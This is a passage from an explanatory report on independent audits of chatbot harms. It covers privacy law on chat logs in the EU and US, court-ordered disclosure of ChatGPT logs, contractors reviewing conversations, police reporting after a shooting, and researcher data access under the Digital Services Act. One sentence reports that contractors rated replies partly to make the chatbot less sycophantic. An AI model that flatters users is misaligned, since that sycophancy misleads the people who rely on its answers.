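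With 2,000 random replies from each group, the auditor could measure the difference in average dependence to within about 0.05 points on the five-point scale, assuming scores have a standard deviation of 0.8. If many more people replied in one group than in the other, the comparison would be less reliable.

The auditor commits in advance to concluding that the memory increased dependency only if sharp rises are more common in group B, its average dependence score is at least 0.1 points higher, and the confidence intervals for both differences are above zero. If late-night use rises but the scores do not, the auditor concludes that the memory keeps people talking longer. If the interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.04 to 0.06, the auditor can rule out an average increase of more than 0.06 points, but a few users could still have become much more dependent. To look for them, the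 auditor would also compare how many people in each group scored 4 or higher.

If the company gave group B a new model on 15 October, the auditor could use only the data from before that date, because afterwards nobody could tell whether the memory or the new model was keeping people up at night.

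## How privacy law limits access to logs

The audit of the chatbot's long memory would also have to comply with privacy law. If the app has users in both Europe and the United States, the company has to follow two sets of rules. Restrictions under the EU's GDPR depend mainly on whether someone could identify the people in the records, while restrictions under the main US federal law depend on whether the records contain what people wrote.

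### Whether the logs are personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, which is information about a person someone has identified or could identify, so an auditor can use anonymous data freely. In September 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on whose ability to identify people determines whether data is personal.

The case, *EDPS v SRB*, followed the failure of a Spanish bank. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the SRB, an EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the advisory firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, which usually means that codes replace names. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

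The court found that an opinion is so closely linked to the person who holds it that a regulator can treat it as information about that person without first analysing its content or effects. This reasoning would cover much of what people type to a chatbot.

The court also found that pseudonymised data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The SRB knew who had written the comments, but if Deloitte had no realistic way to find out, they might not be personal data in Deloitte's hands. The same reasoning could help an auditor. However, the court judged the duty to inform people from the SRB's point of view at the time the SRB collected the comments, so the SRB had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. A chatbot company would likewise have to tell users about an auditor.

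The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, has since drafted advice on when data are anonymous. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out three tests, and data that pass all three are safely anonymous.

| Test | What the data must not allow | How chat logs could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Finding a combination of details that only one person has | Only one account was active on a particular set of nights |
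| No Linkage | Matching a record to other data about the same person | Someone complains on a forum about a chatbot error, and the time matches one log entry |
| No Inference | Working out something about a particular person that depends on that person's data | A count of employees asking about debt falls by one on the day a colleague leaves |

A user-level record will nearly always fail the first test. Suppose an auditor learns only whether each account was active after midnight on each of 30 nights. There are about 1.1 billion (2³⁰) possible patterns, or nearly 2,700 for each of the 400,000 accounts in the imaginary audit. Many people would share the pattern of no activity after midnight, but most people with irregular habits would have a unique one.

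Data that fails a test may still be anonymous if nobody likely to get it could use it to identify a real person, given the cost, time, technology and law involved. A husband who remembers which nights his wife was on her phone might recognise her record, but an auditor who has never met her probably couldn't. The records might therefore count as anonymous when held by an auditor who keeps them secure.

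Conversations are much harder to anonymise, because people mention names, workplaces and illnesses. If even one person in a dataset is identifiable, the board treats the whole dataset as personal data unless its holder handles the parts separately. The board also expects AI agents to make identifying people cheaper and faster.

Under the draft, an auditor's promise not to identify anyone would not be enough, because a contract does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protections. The board seems to have been more flexible about Google, which EU competition rules require to share search data with rivals. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for click data it called highly unique. Talus (2026), the board's chair, warned in the letter that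 the measures might not be sufficient in other cases. Search queries resemble chatbot prompts, but the GDPR does not oblige a chatbot company to share anything with an auditor.

Whether the records are personal data also depends on who the auditor works for. For independent researchers, the board considers whether they could identify the users themselves. If an auditor analyses the records on the company's instructions and the company can identify its users, the records are personal data for both.

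The EU's definition of personal data may change. The European Commission proposed a narrower one in November 2025. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

### Legal basis, purpose and health data

If the data are personal, the company and the auditor each need one of the GDPR's six legal bases for processing them. The company needs one even to anonymise the data. Consent is the most straightforward, but it limits the audit to volunteers. The company could instead rely on legitimate interests if it shows that the audit has a worthwhile aim and needs the data, and that users' interests do not outweigh that aim. A regulator would normally rely on powers that the law gives it.

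Privacy law makes an audit easier if it counts as scientific research. In draft guidelines from April, EDPB (2026) lists six factors: a methodical approach, ethical standards, results that others can check, independence, suitable objectives, and the potential to add to existing knowledge or apply it in new ways. The board presumes that work meeting all six is research, and a company can still argue that work qualifies if it doesn't meet them all.

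According to Hogan Lovells' *EDPB Guidelines on processing personal data for scientific research* (2026), independence includes the freedom to choose the questions and publish the results. Some existing arrangements limit that freedom. For example, Anthropic kept a veto over publication of one of the reviews of its risk report. If a company demanded the same veto over a study of its users, the veto would weaken the auditor's claim to be independent and therefore one of the best legal arguments for sharing the data.

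People send messages to a chatbot to get answers, so using those messages to study dependency is a new purpose. For most new purposes, a company has to assess whether the new use is close enough to the original one to be compatible with it. It can skip this test for research, but it still has to check that its original legal basis is suitable. A company that processes messages because it needs them to answer users can't rely on that basis for an audit, since it doesn't need an audit to answer them.

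Health data create the most difficulty. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and several other subjects unless an exception applies. Rutgers found that health was the main subject of one in ten ChatGPT conversations, so a random sample of 50 conversations would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one about health. If the sensitive parts of a dataset can't be separated from the rest, the stricter rules apply to the whole dataset. The self-harm flags in the imaginary audit are probably health data, though minutes of use alone are not.

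One exception is explicit consent, and another covers research that has a basis in EU or national law. Hogan Lovells reports that the draft guidelines accept the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on sharing health data, as such a basis. That regulation is aimed mainly at the health sector and may not cover a chatbot company's logs. An auditor who wanted to study suicidal conversations without asking each user might therefore need a basis in national law, which differs from country to country.

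### Research safeguards and notice to users

Article 89 of the GDPR requires researchers to adopt safeguards. They should anonymise the data if they can still do the research that way, and otherwise replace names with codes. Secure rooms, ethics committees and confidentiality agreements can add protection. In return, the GDPR lets researchers keep data for longer and sometimes refuse a user's request to delete data or stop using it.

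According to Sidley's *Scientific Research and the GDPR* (2026), the board would let researchers refuse to delete data only if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Researchers could reject an objection to data processing only if the processing was strictly necessary for research in the public interest.

Deletion requests can distort a study of harm. In the imaginary audit, 1,300 of the 200,000 users with the long memory (0.65%) had a sharp rise in late-night use. Suppose 20% of those 1,300 asked the company to delete their records, perhaps because they regretted how much they had used the app, and 5% of the other users did the same. The measured rate would fall to 0.55%. The auditor would have to show that a bias of this size was serious enough to justify keeping the records of people who had asked for them to be deleted.

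The company also has to tell users about the research. According to Hogan Lovells, the board would accept indirect notice, by a method likely to reach people, when contacting them again is impracticable. A chatbot company that has its users' email addresses would struggle to argue that it can't contact them. Notice may affect the results, since people who learn that someone is studying late-night use might log off earlier or switch to another chatbot.

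### Slow harm and data minimisation

The GDPR requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need (data minimisation) and to delete it when they no longer need it (storage limitation). Both principles conflict with studies of harm that develops slowly, which need old records linked by a code that stays the same for each person. Those records are also the most likely to reveal who someone is.

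Privacy law conflicts less with an audit that has a definite aim, because how much data a company needs depends on the purpose. A company that plans to study whether the long memory increases late-night use can justify keeping daily totals for five months, but not keeping every conversation in case someone finds a use for it. Sidley notes that under the draft guidelines, researchers may not store data for unspecified future research. They would need a reasonably foreseeable project and a defined retention period.

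Deletion rules conflict with research into harms that nobody foresaw. OpenAI did not study emotional attachment to ChatGPT until almost two years after launch, and a strict deletion schedule would have erased the earliest records by then.

Keeping weekly totals after deleting the messages would ease the conflict between privacy law and auditing. A year of weekly totals for hours of use, late-night hours and safety flags is only 156 numbers per account. Each record could carry a code in place of the account name, and an outside trustee could hold the list matching codes to accounts, so that neither the auditor nor the trustee alone could trace a record to a person. The records would still be personal data for anyone who could combine them with the list.

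### Content and other records in US law

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The most important federal statute for chat logs is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with services such as email in mind. It bans certain companies that provide communication or computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications. Customers can sue a company that knowingly violates the act. The minimum damages are $1,000 per person, which could come to $1 billion for a sample containing a million people's chats, although courts have disagreed about whether people must first prove a loss.

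Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that it does. For over 20 years, courts have treated data passing between a person and a website as electronic communications, even though one end is a computer. They have also counted search queries as content. By the same reasoning, a prompt and the chatbot's reply are both content. The federal government seems to agree, since an agent cited the Act when seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Pfefferkorn admits, however, that the agent may have just copied an email template. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought the Act probably covers many chatbots.

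The best argument against coverage is the statute's wording. One of the bans in *Sec. 2702* protects material only if a company holds it "solely" to provide storage or computer processing and has no authority to access the contents for other services. A company that trains its models on users' chats might fall outside this ban. In 2024 a California appeals court used similar reasoning to find that the Act did not protect content held by Snap and Meta, and the state's supreme court agreed to review the decision. If courts applied this reasoning to chatbots, users could lose protection because the company already used their chats for its own purposes.

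If the Act applies, what a company may share depends on the type of record and who is asking. The table leaves out some narrower exceptions.

| Who is asking | Contents of chats | Other account records, such as times of use |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researcher | The company needs the user's consent | The Act lets the company share them |
| Government body | Normally requires a warrant, the user's consent or an emergency | Requires legal process, the user's consent or an emergency |

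A company could therefore give a university the usage times in the imaginary audit but could not volunteer them to a government regulator. Removing names matters much less under the Act than it does in Europe, because the Act protects a message's contents whether or not anyone knows who wrote it. An auditor could be allowed to receive thoroughly anonymised messages under the GDPR that the Act would still protect. But the Act lets a researcher receive a list of named users and their hours of use, which would plainly be personal data in Europe.

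User consent is the clearest legal basis for giving an auditor messages. A company could offer a separate setting for sharing chats with approved researchers. Relying on a line in the terms of service would be riskier, since a court might find that users had never agreed to let outside researchers read their chats. The emergency exception is of no use to an ordinary auditor. It allows, but does not require, a company to give message contents to a government body if the company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

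State laws add further limits. Washington's My Health My Data Act generally requires separate consent for collecting and sharing consumer health data. Its definition includes health information that a company infers from other data, so a label such as "possible suicidal intent" could count as health data. The law exempts some research that follows federal rules on human subjects. The federal medical privacy law, HIPAA, mainly covers healthcare providers and insurers, so it usually doesn't apply when someone describes symptoms to an ordinary chatbot.

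California's privacy law exempts de-identified data if the company takes reasonable steps to prevent identification, publicly commits to keeping the data de-identified, and requires recipients by contract to follow the same rules. The contract is part of the legal definition in California, while in Europe it can only support technical protections. An auditor whose logs cover users from both places would have to meet the stricter European standard for the Europeans.

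### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

The largest known disclosure of chat logs to outsiders resulted from a copyright dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other publishers brought similar claims. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that the order undermined its privacy promises. Its duty to preserve new logs ended that September.

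The publishers also wanted to examine the logs. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI argued that nearly all of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. It proposed searching for conversations that involved the publishers' work and producing only those, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

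Wang rejected this because conversations without any of the publishers' content could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The court would need those conversations to tell whether copied articles made up a large or small share of what people did with ChatGPT.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes three safeguards that satisfied Wang. The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited how the parties could use it. In December Wang refused to reconsider, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

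Stein applied a deferential standard, so the ruling means that Wang's balance was acceptable, without deciding whether it was the only reasonable one. The lawsuit was still pending in November 2026.

The orders show that a US court can consider a large sample of chats safe enough to share under strict conditions. The publishers could demand the logs because they were suing OpenAI and the logs were evidence. Auditors and other outsiders with no lawsuit have no such right, and the protective order governs what the publishers may do with the data. Some litigants may also fail to get logs. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Stored Communications Act probably bars civil subpoenas to AI companies for the content of their customers' chats.

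### Contractors who read the chats

While OpenAI was resisting disclosure to the publishers, outside contractors were already reading ChatGPT conversations. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of them to rate the chatbot's replies, partly to make it less sycophantic. The contractors could see whole conversations but not usernames. OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details could get through.

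Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the contractors could also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, which sometimes indicated where the person might live. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it had told users about the reviewers, but pointed to a help page after the story came out. Under *EDPS v SRB*, OpenAI's duty to inform its European users does not depend on whether a contractor could identify them. It is still an open question whether a help page is clear and prominent enough to meet that duty. Anthropic said it also has people review conversations from users who have switched on the relevant setting, after removing account identifiers.

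Critics of the AI companies see this as strong evidence that the companies invoke privacy selectively. A contractor can read someone's account of a failing marriage to improve the product, but an academic can't read it to study whether the product makes such marriages worse. The companies also run classifiers over private chats and publish research based on them. If removing names and limiting access make this acceptable, the same precautions should answer much of the privacy objection to an audit.

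Privacy law gives companies some reason to treat independent auditors differently from contractors. Under the GDPR, a contractor who follows OpenAI's instructions is normally a processor, so OpenAI remains responsible and the contractor may not use the data for anything else. An independent auditor decides what to study, and is therefore a separate controller that needs its own legal basis. The auditor could avoid some of these requirements by working as the company's processor, but would then have to take instructions from the company it is auditing.

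This difference explains why an auditor may need more paperwork than a contractor, but not why a company would refuse to run an auditor's query on its own computers, since nobody outside the company would read the conversations.

### Logs as a tool of surveillance

Privacy advocates also object that law enforcement can obtain chat logs even if every company and auditor behaves well. Pfefferkorn describes the logs as a "treasure trove" for law enforcement, and they become more complete as chatbots remember more. US agents have used warrants to get users' data from OpenAI and xAI. In the OpenAI case, the company located an account from particular prompts and replies. Pfefferkorn infers that it could also list everyone who had typed a given prompt, which might include journalists, novelists and people who were just curious.

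Google's experience suggests how quickly police demands for user data can grow. Police began sending it geofence warrants, which they use to find out which devices were in a certain area at a certain time. After Google started complying, these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

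Chatbot companies should avoid holding data that they don't want to hand over, but long retention for audits would make them hold more of it. An auditor's copy would create a second target for police and hackers. It might also have less legal protection than the original, because the Stored Communications Act binds companies that provide services to the public, not everyone who holds a copy of a message.

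People who fear being watched may also stop being candid. That would be a serious loss for someone who has told only a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. It would damage the audit too, because users would leave the most important evidence out of their conversations. These arguments are very strong against copying conversations or storing them for years. They are weaker against a query that runs on data the company already holds and releases only totals, although even such a query gives the company a reason to keep data longer.

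### When a company should tell the police

A mass shooting by an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 led to demands for companies to disclose more. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious harm to others. It contacted the police after the attack.

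OpenAI later said it had changed its criteria and would have reported the account under the new ones. It also found that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban.

Privacy laws in the US and Canada have emergency exceptions, so they did not force OpenAI to stay silent if it believed that someone was in danger. The US exception applies only if the company believes in good faith that the danger requires disclosure without delay, so OpenAI could not have used it just because the messages were disturbing. Outsiders can't judge whether the June messages met that standard without reading them.

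The strongest argument for reporting sooner is that the company and the police may each hold part of the evidence. Police had been to the shooter's home over mental health concerns. An account that looks ambiguous to OpenAI might look alarming to an officer who knows that history. A ban also does little to protect anyone if the user can open another account, and the company may then know less about what that person does next.

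The case for a high threshold is that most people who write about violence never commit any. As with misuse campaigns, even a good detector would mostly flag harmless people. If 90 of a service's 900 million users are planning an attack, a detector that wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others will raise about 90,000 false alarms. Human reviewers could remove many of these, but police would still visit some people in distress because of something they told a chatbot.

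An auditor could inform this debate without learning anyone's name. The company could release how many accounts it banned over violence, how many it reported to the police, and how many banned users it later found using new accounts. It could also let the auditor review a sample of the decisions, with users' consent or in whatever form the law allows. The auditor would also need police records to find out how many people the company should have reported.

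### What the law forbids and what companies decline

A company that refuses an auditor's request may be obeying the law, avoiding a legal risk or protecting its own interests. The table shows how the rules apply to five requests from an independent researcher. For Europe, we assume that the company has a legal basis and has told its users.

| Request | EU law | US law | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
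| Totals from the company's own analysis | Legal to share if they are anonymous | Generally legal | The company's choice |
| Totals from the auditor's query, run by the company | Legal to share if they are anonymous, but queries about health need an Article 9 exception | Probably legal, since no messages leave the company | The company's choice, except for health in Europe |
| Times of use for each account, under codes | Possible as research with safeguards | The Stored Communications Act allows it, but state laws may add conditions | Legal work and the company's choice |
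| Conversations from users who agree | Possible with explicit consent | Possible with consent | The company's choice |
| A random sample of everyone's conversations | Very difficult, because it would include health data | Probably illegal without consent if the Act covers chatbots | The law |

The second row needs a qualification because the US definition of contents includes any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Read literally, this could cover even a label such as "help users decline social invitations". Companies regularly publish such labels, and a label that describes thousands of people is very different from the disclosures Congress was trying to prevent, but a cautious lawyer might still raise the point.

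EU regulators can fine an AI company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the GDPR's main rules, and US users can sue it for disclosing their messages. Neither the GDPR nor the Stored Communications Act penalises it for refusing a researcher's request for logs. A company that is unsure whether a request is legal therefore has a strong incentive to refuse, even when the audit would do far more good than harm.

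Lawmakers could change this by requiring access and specifying the safeguards. The EU has done so for Google's search data and, under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, for researchers who study large online platforms. A legal duty to share data would give the company a firmer basis for doing so and make refusal risky too.

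## What social media researcher access has taught

Before the Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers could get internal data from social media platforms only through the companies' voluntary schemes, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Some researchers collected data themselves instead. The table shows who controlled five of these early arrangements.

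| Arrangement | Who chose the data | Who could check the data | Who could end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One: counts of how Facebook users viewed and shared links | Facebook, after talks with academics | Only Facebook had the original records | Facebook |
| CrowdTangle: a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram | Facebook | Anyone, by looking up a post | Facebook |
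| Twitter's free research access: public tweets in bulk | Researchers, from what was public | Anyone, by looking up a tweet | Twitter |
| NYU Ad Observatory: ads that volunteers saw on Facebook | The researchers | Anyone could inspect the software that collected them | The volunteers, though Facebook could obstruct the researchers |
| The 2020 election studies: experiments on Facebook and Instagram feeds | Academics and Facebook together | Only Facebook's staff had the raw data | Facebook |

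### The missing half of Facebook's US users

In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz. This gave Facebook good reason to worry about giving data to researchers, but it was also under pressure to be more open about its effect on elections. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One to address both concerns. Academics would choose the projects, charitable foundations would pay for them, and Facebook would supply the data but have no say over what the researchers published.

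The main dataset arrived in February 2020 after long delays. It covered about 38 million links and showed how often people had viewed, clicked and shared each one. The counts were broken down by age, gender and country, and by political leaning for US users. Facebook used differential privacy, adding noise to the counts to protect users, and published how much noise it had added so researchers could allow for it.

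In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data it had given researchers left out about half of its US users, because it had included only people whose political leaning it could infer from their activity. Researchers had been unable to allow for this mistake because they did not know about it. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed that the dataset did not match a report on popular content that Facebook had published in August.

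Suppose 30% of the politically active half of users saw a false story and 10% of the other half did. The true share is 20%, but anyone using the dataset would have reported 30%, even if it had contained more links or less noise.

Social Science One protected academics' freedom to choose research questions and publish their findings, but it gave nobody outside Facebook the job of checking that the data were complete. If Facebook had stated how many US users the dataset covered, researchers could have compared that with the number it reported to investors and might have discovered the error.

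### Tools that companies switched off

CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016, counted the likes, comments and shares on public posts. In 2020 a New York Times reporter used it to publish a daily list of the most popular links from US Facebook pages, and right-wing commentators often dominated it. Facebook executives said the list was misleading because CrowdTangle measured reactions, and many people look at posts without reacting. They had a point, but Facebook had the view counts and could have added them. Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, and the company, by then renamed Meta, closed the tool in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election.

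Twitter let approved academics download millions of public tweets a month for free until 2023, when the company, by then under Elon Musk, withdrew the offer. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes this withdrawal as part of a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and researchers' access to data.

The closures did the most damage to studies of gradual change. A researcher who had followed the same accounts for two years could no longer extend the series without paying. The package equivalent to the access X later offered approved researchers cost at least $5,000 a month, or $120,000 for another two years.

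### Ads collected by volunteers

A team at New York University tried to avoid depending on Facebook by recruiting its users. In 2020 the team released a browser extension that copied the ads each volunteer saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanation for showing them. It published the ads on a site, the Ad Observatory. Facebook already had a public archive of political ads, but the archive did not show how advertisers had targeted them. The team also found political ads that Facebook had failed to label.

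Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US election. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to the ad archive and CrowdTangle. Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and cited a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

The researchers answered that those people were advertisers, whose ads were public anyway. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect posts or information about volunteers' friends. The FTC told Facebook that its order did not prevent good-faith research in the public interest.

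Facebook could not remove the extension from volunteers' computers, so this kind of collection is harder for a company to shut down than a tool it owns. But the researchers needed Facebook accounts and access to its other data, which Facebook could take away.

### The 2020 election studies

Facebook was more cooperative with a group of 17 academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker. The company and the academics designed experiments to test how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the 2020 US election. Users who agreed to take part had their feeds altered for about three months from late September, and answered surveys before and after.

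One experiment showed people the newest posts first instead of letting the usual algorithm rank them. A second removed reshared posts, and a third cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of the changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. The newest-first feed made people spend less time on the platforms and showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.

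To protect their independence, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, took no pay from Facebook, and had the final say over the content of their papers. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was invited to observe the project. He thought the research was sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because outsiders had to rely on Meta to tell them what data existed and to handle the raw records. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports Wagner's conclusion that laws enabling independent research are indispensable. It also reports that some platforms have proposed a similar model, in which researchers would state hypotheses and the company would test them.

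The first papers came out in 2023. A year later, Bagchi and colleagues found that Facebook had introduced temporary measures around the election to make misinformation less visible, and that the published study of the newest-first experiment did not mention them. According to Pierri and colleagues, this made the platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally are.

The emergency measures matter because people with the ordinary feed were the comparison group. Suppose untrustworthy sources usually supply 4% of posts in the ordinary feed and 5% in a newest-first feed. If the measures cut the 4% to 3%, the algorithm will appear to lower the share by two percentage points instead of the usual one.

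Meta replied that it had announced the measures publicly when it introduced them. The researchers defended their comparison and pointed out that they had warned in the paper that a different algorithm might give different results. But a reader of the paper could not have known that the algorithm had been different from normal. The finding on polarisation is less affected, because Bagchi and colleagues looked at exposure to misinformation and did not test whether the measures changed anyone's attitudes.

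### How Article 40 works

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022. Its strictest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, counts ChatGPT among the most recently designated services. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

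Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Both are for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being.

| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| What it covers | Anything people can see on the service, in real time where technically possible | Internal data, such as records of how the platform recommends or removes posts |
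| Who can apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profits or with no affiliation | Independent researchers at a recognised research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |

Researchers who want non-public data have to become "vetted researchers" for a particular project. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026), in *Seeing in the dark*, set out most of the procedure:

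1. The researchers apply through an online portal run by the Commission. They describe the data they want, the risk they will study and how they will protect the data, and explain why the data and time period are "necessary for, and proportionate to" the research.
2. A Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that each EU country appoints under the DSA, assesses the application. The coordinator that decides is the one in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters, which is usually Ireland.
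3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data with a deadline.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would create serious security weaknesses or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days.
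5. The platform provides the data, and the researchers publish their results free of charge.

The European Commission added the practical details in July 2025 in a delegated act, a set of rules that fills gaps in a law. The act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data and suggest how researchers might access each kind, but a coordinator can overrule these suggestions. It also forbids platforms from imposing storage or deletion rules that could hinder vetted researchers' work. Under the DSA itself, commercial interests should not lead a company to refuse data the research needs.

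The hardest part of an application may be showing that the data are necessary and proportionate. Researchers who have never seen a company's records have to specify which ones they need. Botero Arcila and colleagues argue that coordinators should interpret this requirement broadly and allow access to "system-level" data, which describe how a whole platform works over a period.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a video app steers teenagers toward extreme dieting. A request for every video tagged "diet" would be easy to justify, but it would miss videos that use slang the researcher doesn't know. Daily totals of the app's recommendations to teenagers, sorted by topic, would be more likely to reveal the pattern.

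People usually object to broad access because it exposes more people's data and more of the company's secrets. That is a good reason not to hand over every teenager's viewing history, but a weak reason to withhold totals. A researcher could use the totals to decide which detailed records to request in a second application. However, each application can take about 80 working days to decide, so two could take eight months.

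CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* raises the concern that coordinators have too much discretion over whom to approve. It also notes that they can reject a request because the data are available elsewhere, which leaves the researcher to show why the other source is not good enough.

### Fines and delays over public data

X is the only company the Commission has fined for denying researchers data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including €40 million for restricting access to public data. US lawmakers later published the decision, and *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes its findings about X's conduct.

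For the first five months after the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees worked part-time on the applications. They often asked an applicant for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another.

X had also interpreted the law so narrowly that few people could qualify. The Commission ruled that companies cannot reject researchers because they live outside the EU or don't belong to an institution, and cannot charge them for access. Researchers may study both how people use a platform and how the company designed it. A company's terms of service cannot prohibit qualified researchers from scraping, or using software to copy what is publicly visible on a site.

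Getting X to comply with the Digital Services Act has been slow. The European Commission opened its case in December 2023 and did not accept X's plan to fix the problems until July 2026. A board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient overall, partly because of how X proposed to audit the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X had six months from the Commission's acceptance to carry out the plan, so researchers may have to wait until 2027 to find out whether it works.

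Meta and TikTok give researchers more access than X did, but control it tightly. Democracy Reporting International's *Overview of Platform Data Access Mechanisms (2025)* (2025) compares the platforms' terms. TikTok lets academics download public data, but civil society groups must work in a "clean room", a controlled online workspace where TikTok checks every script they write and releases only totals. Meta also limits most exports to totals. TikTok requires seven days to review a paper before publication, and X can order researchers to delete their data within 24 hours.

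These conditions are hard to justify for posts that anyone can read. YouTube allows approved researchers to scrape, which suggests that companies can protect users without a clean room. Democracy Reporting International also found that companies had stopped publishing how many applications they received, approved and rejected. Without the leaked figure for May 2024, researchers' complaints would have been outsiders' only evidence of how rarely X approved applications.

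In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta denied breaking the law (Slaughter and May, *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA*). On 30 November 2026 Meta settled another part of the case by promising to make illegal posts easier to report. The findings on researcher access remained unresolved (Stanciuc, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, 2026).

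One of CrowdTangle's main uses was letting outsiders monitor elections in real time, and the Commission is also still investigating the lack of a good tool for this. A spokesperson quoted in The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) said platforms had not offered strong enough commitments in the areas still open.

Some disputes have gone to court. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published research on hate speech on the platform, and a US judge dismissed the case in March 2024. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International data about that month's German election, and X challenged the order. A legal right to real-time data does little to help researchers monitor an election if the court case outlasts the campaign. Marsh and Seiling say it is still unclear how researchers should contest a platform's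 refusal.

### Forty-nine requests and no approvals

The route to non-public data has produced even less so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were assessing them. Most were for social media data, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. Four months later, coordinators still had not approved any, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarised in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (2026).

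In *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), Goanta and Iamnitchi describe how their team's application, one of the first, was turned down. The team wanted to study how influencers and live streams made money from political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably provide, and for internal material such as posts users had reported and the company's guidelines for moderators. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and were rejected on 19 February 2026.

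The application failed five of the seven criteria. The team had not adequately shown that they qualified as researchers, were free of commercial interests, could keep the data secure, needed all the data and the periods they asked for, or could publish without exposing personal information. They worked full-time at two Dutch universities, but had submitted proof of this in a language that the Irish regulator does not officially use. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to govern the decision, then learned that the Dutch regulator's assessment was only an opinion and that the decision fell under Irish law.

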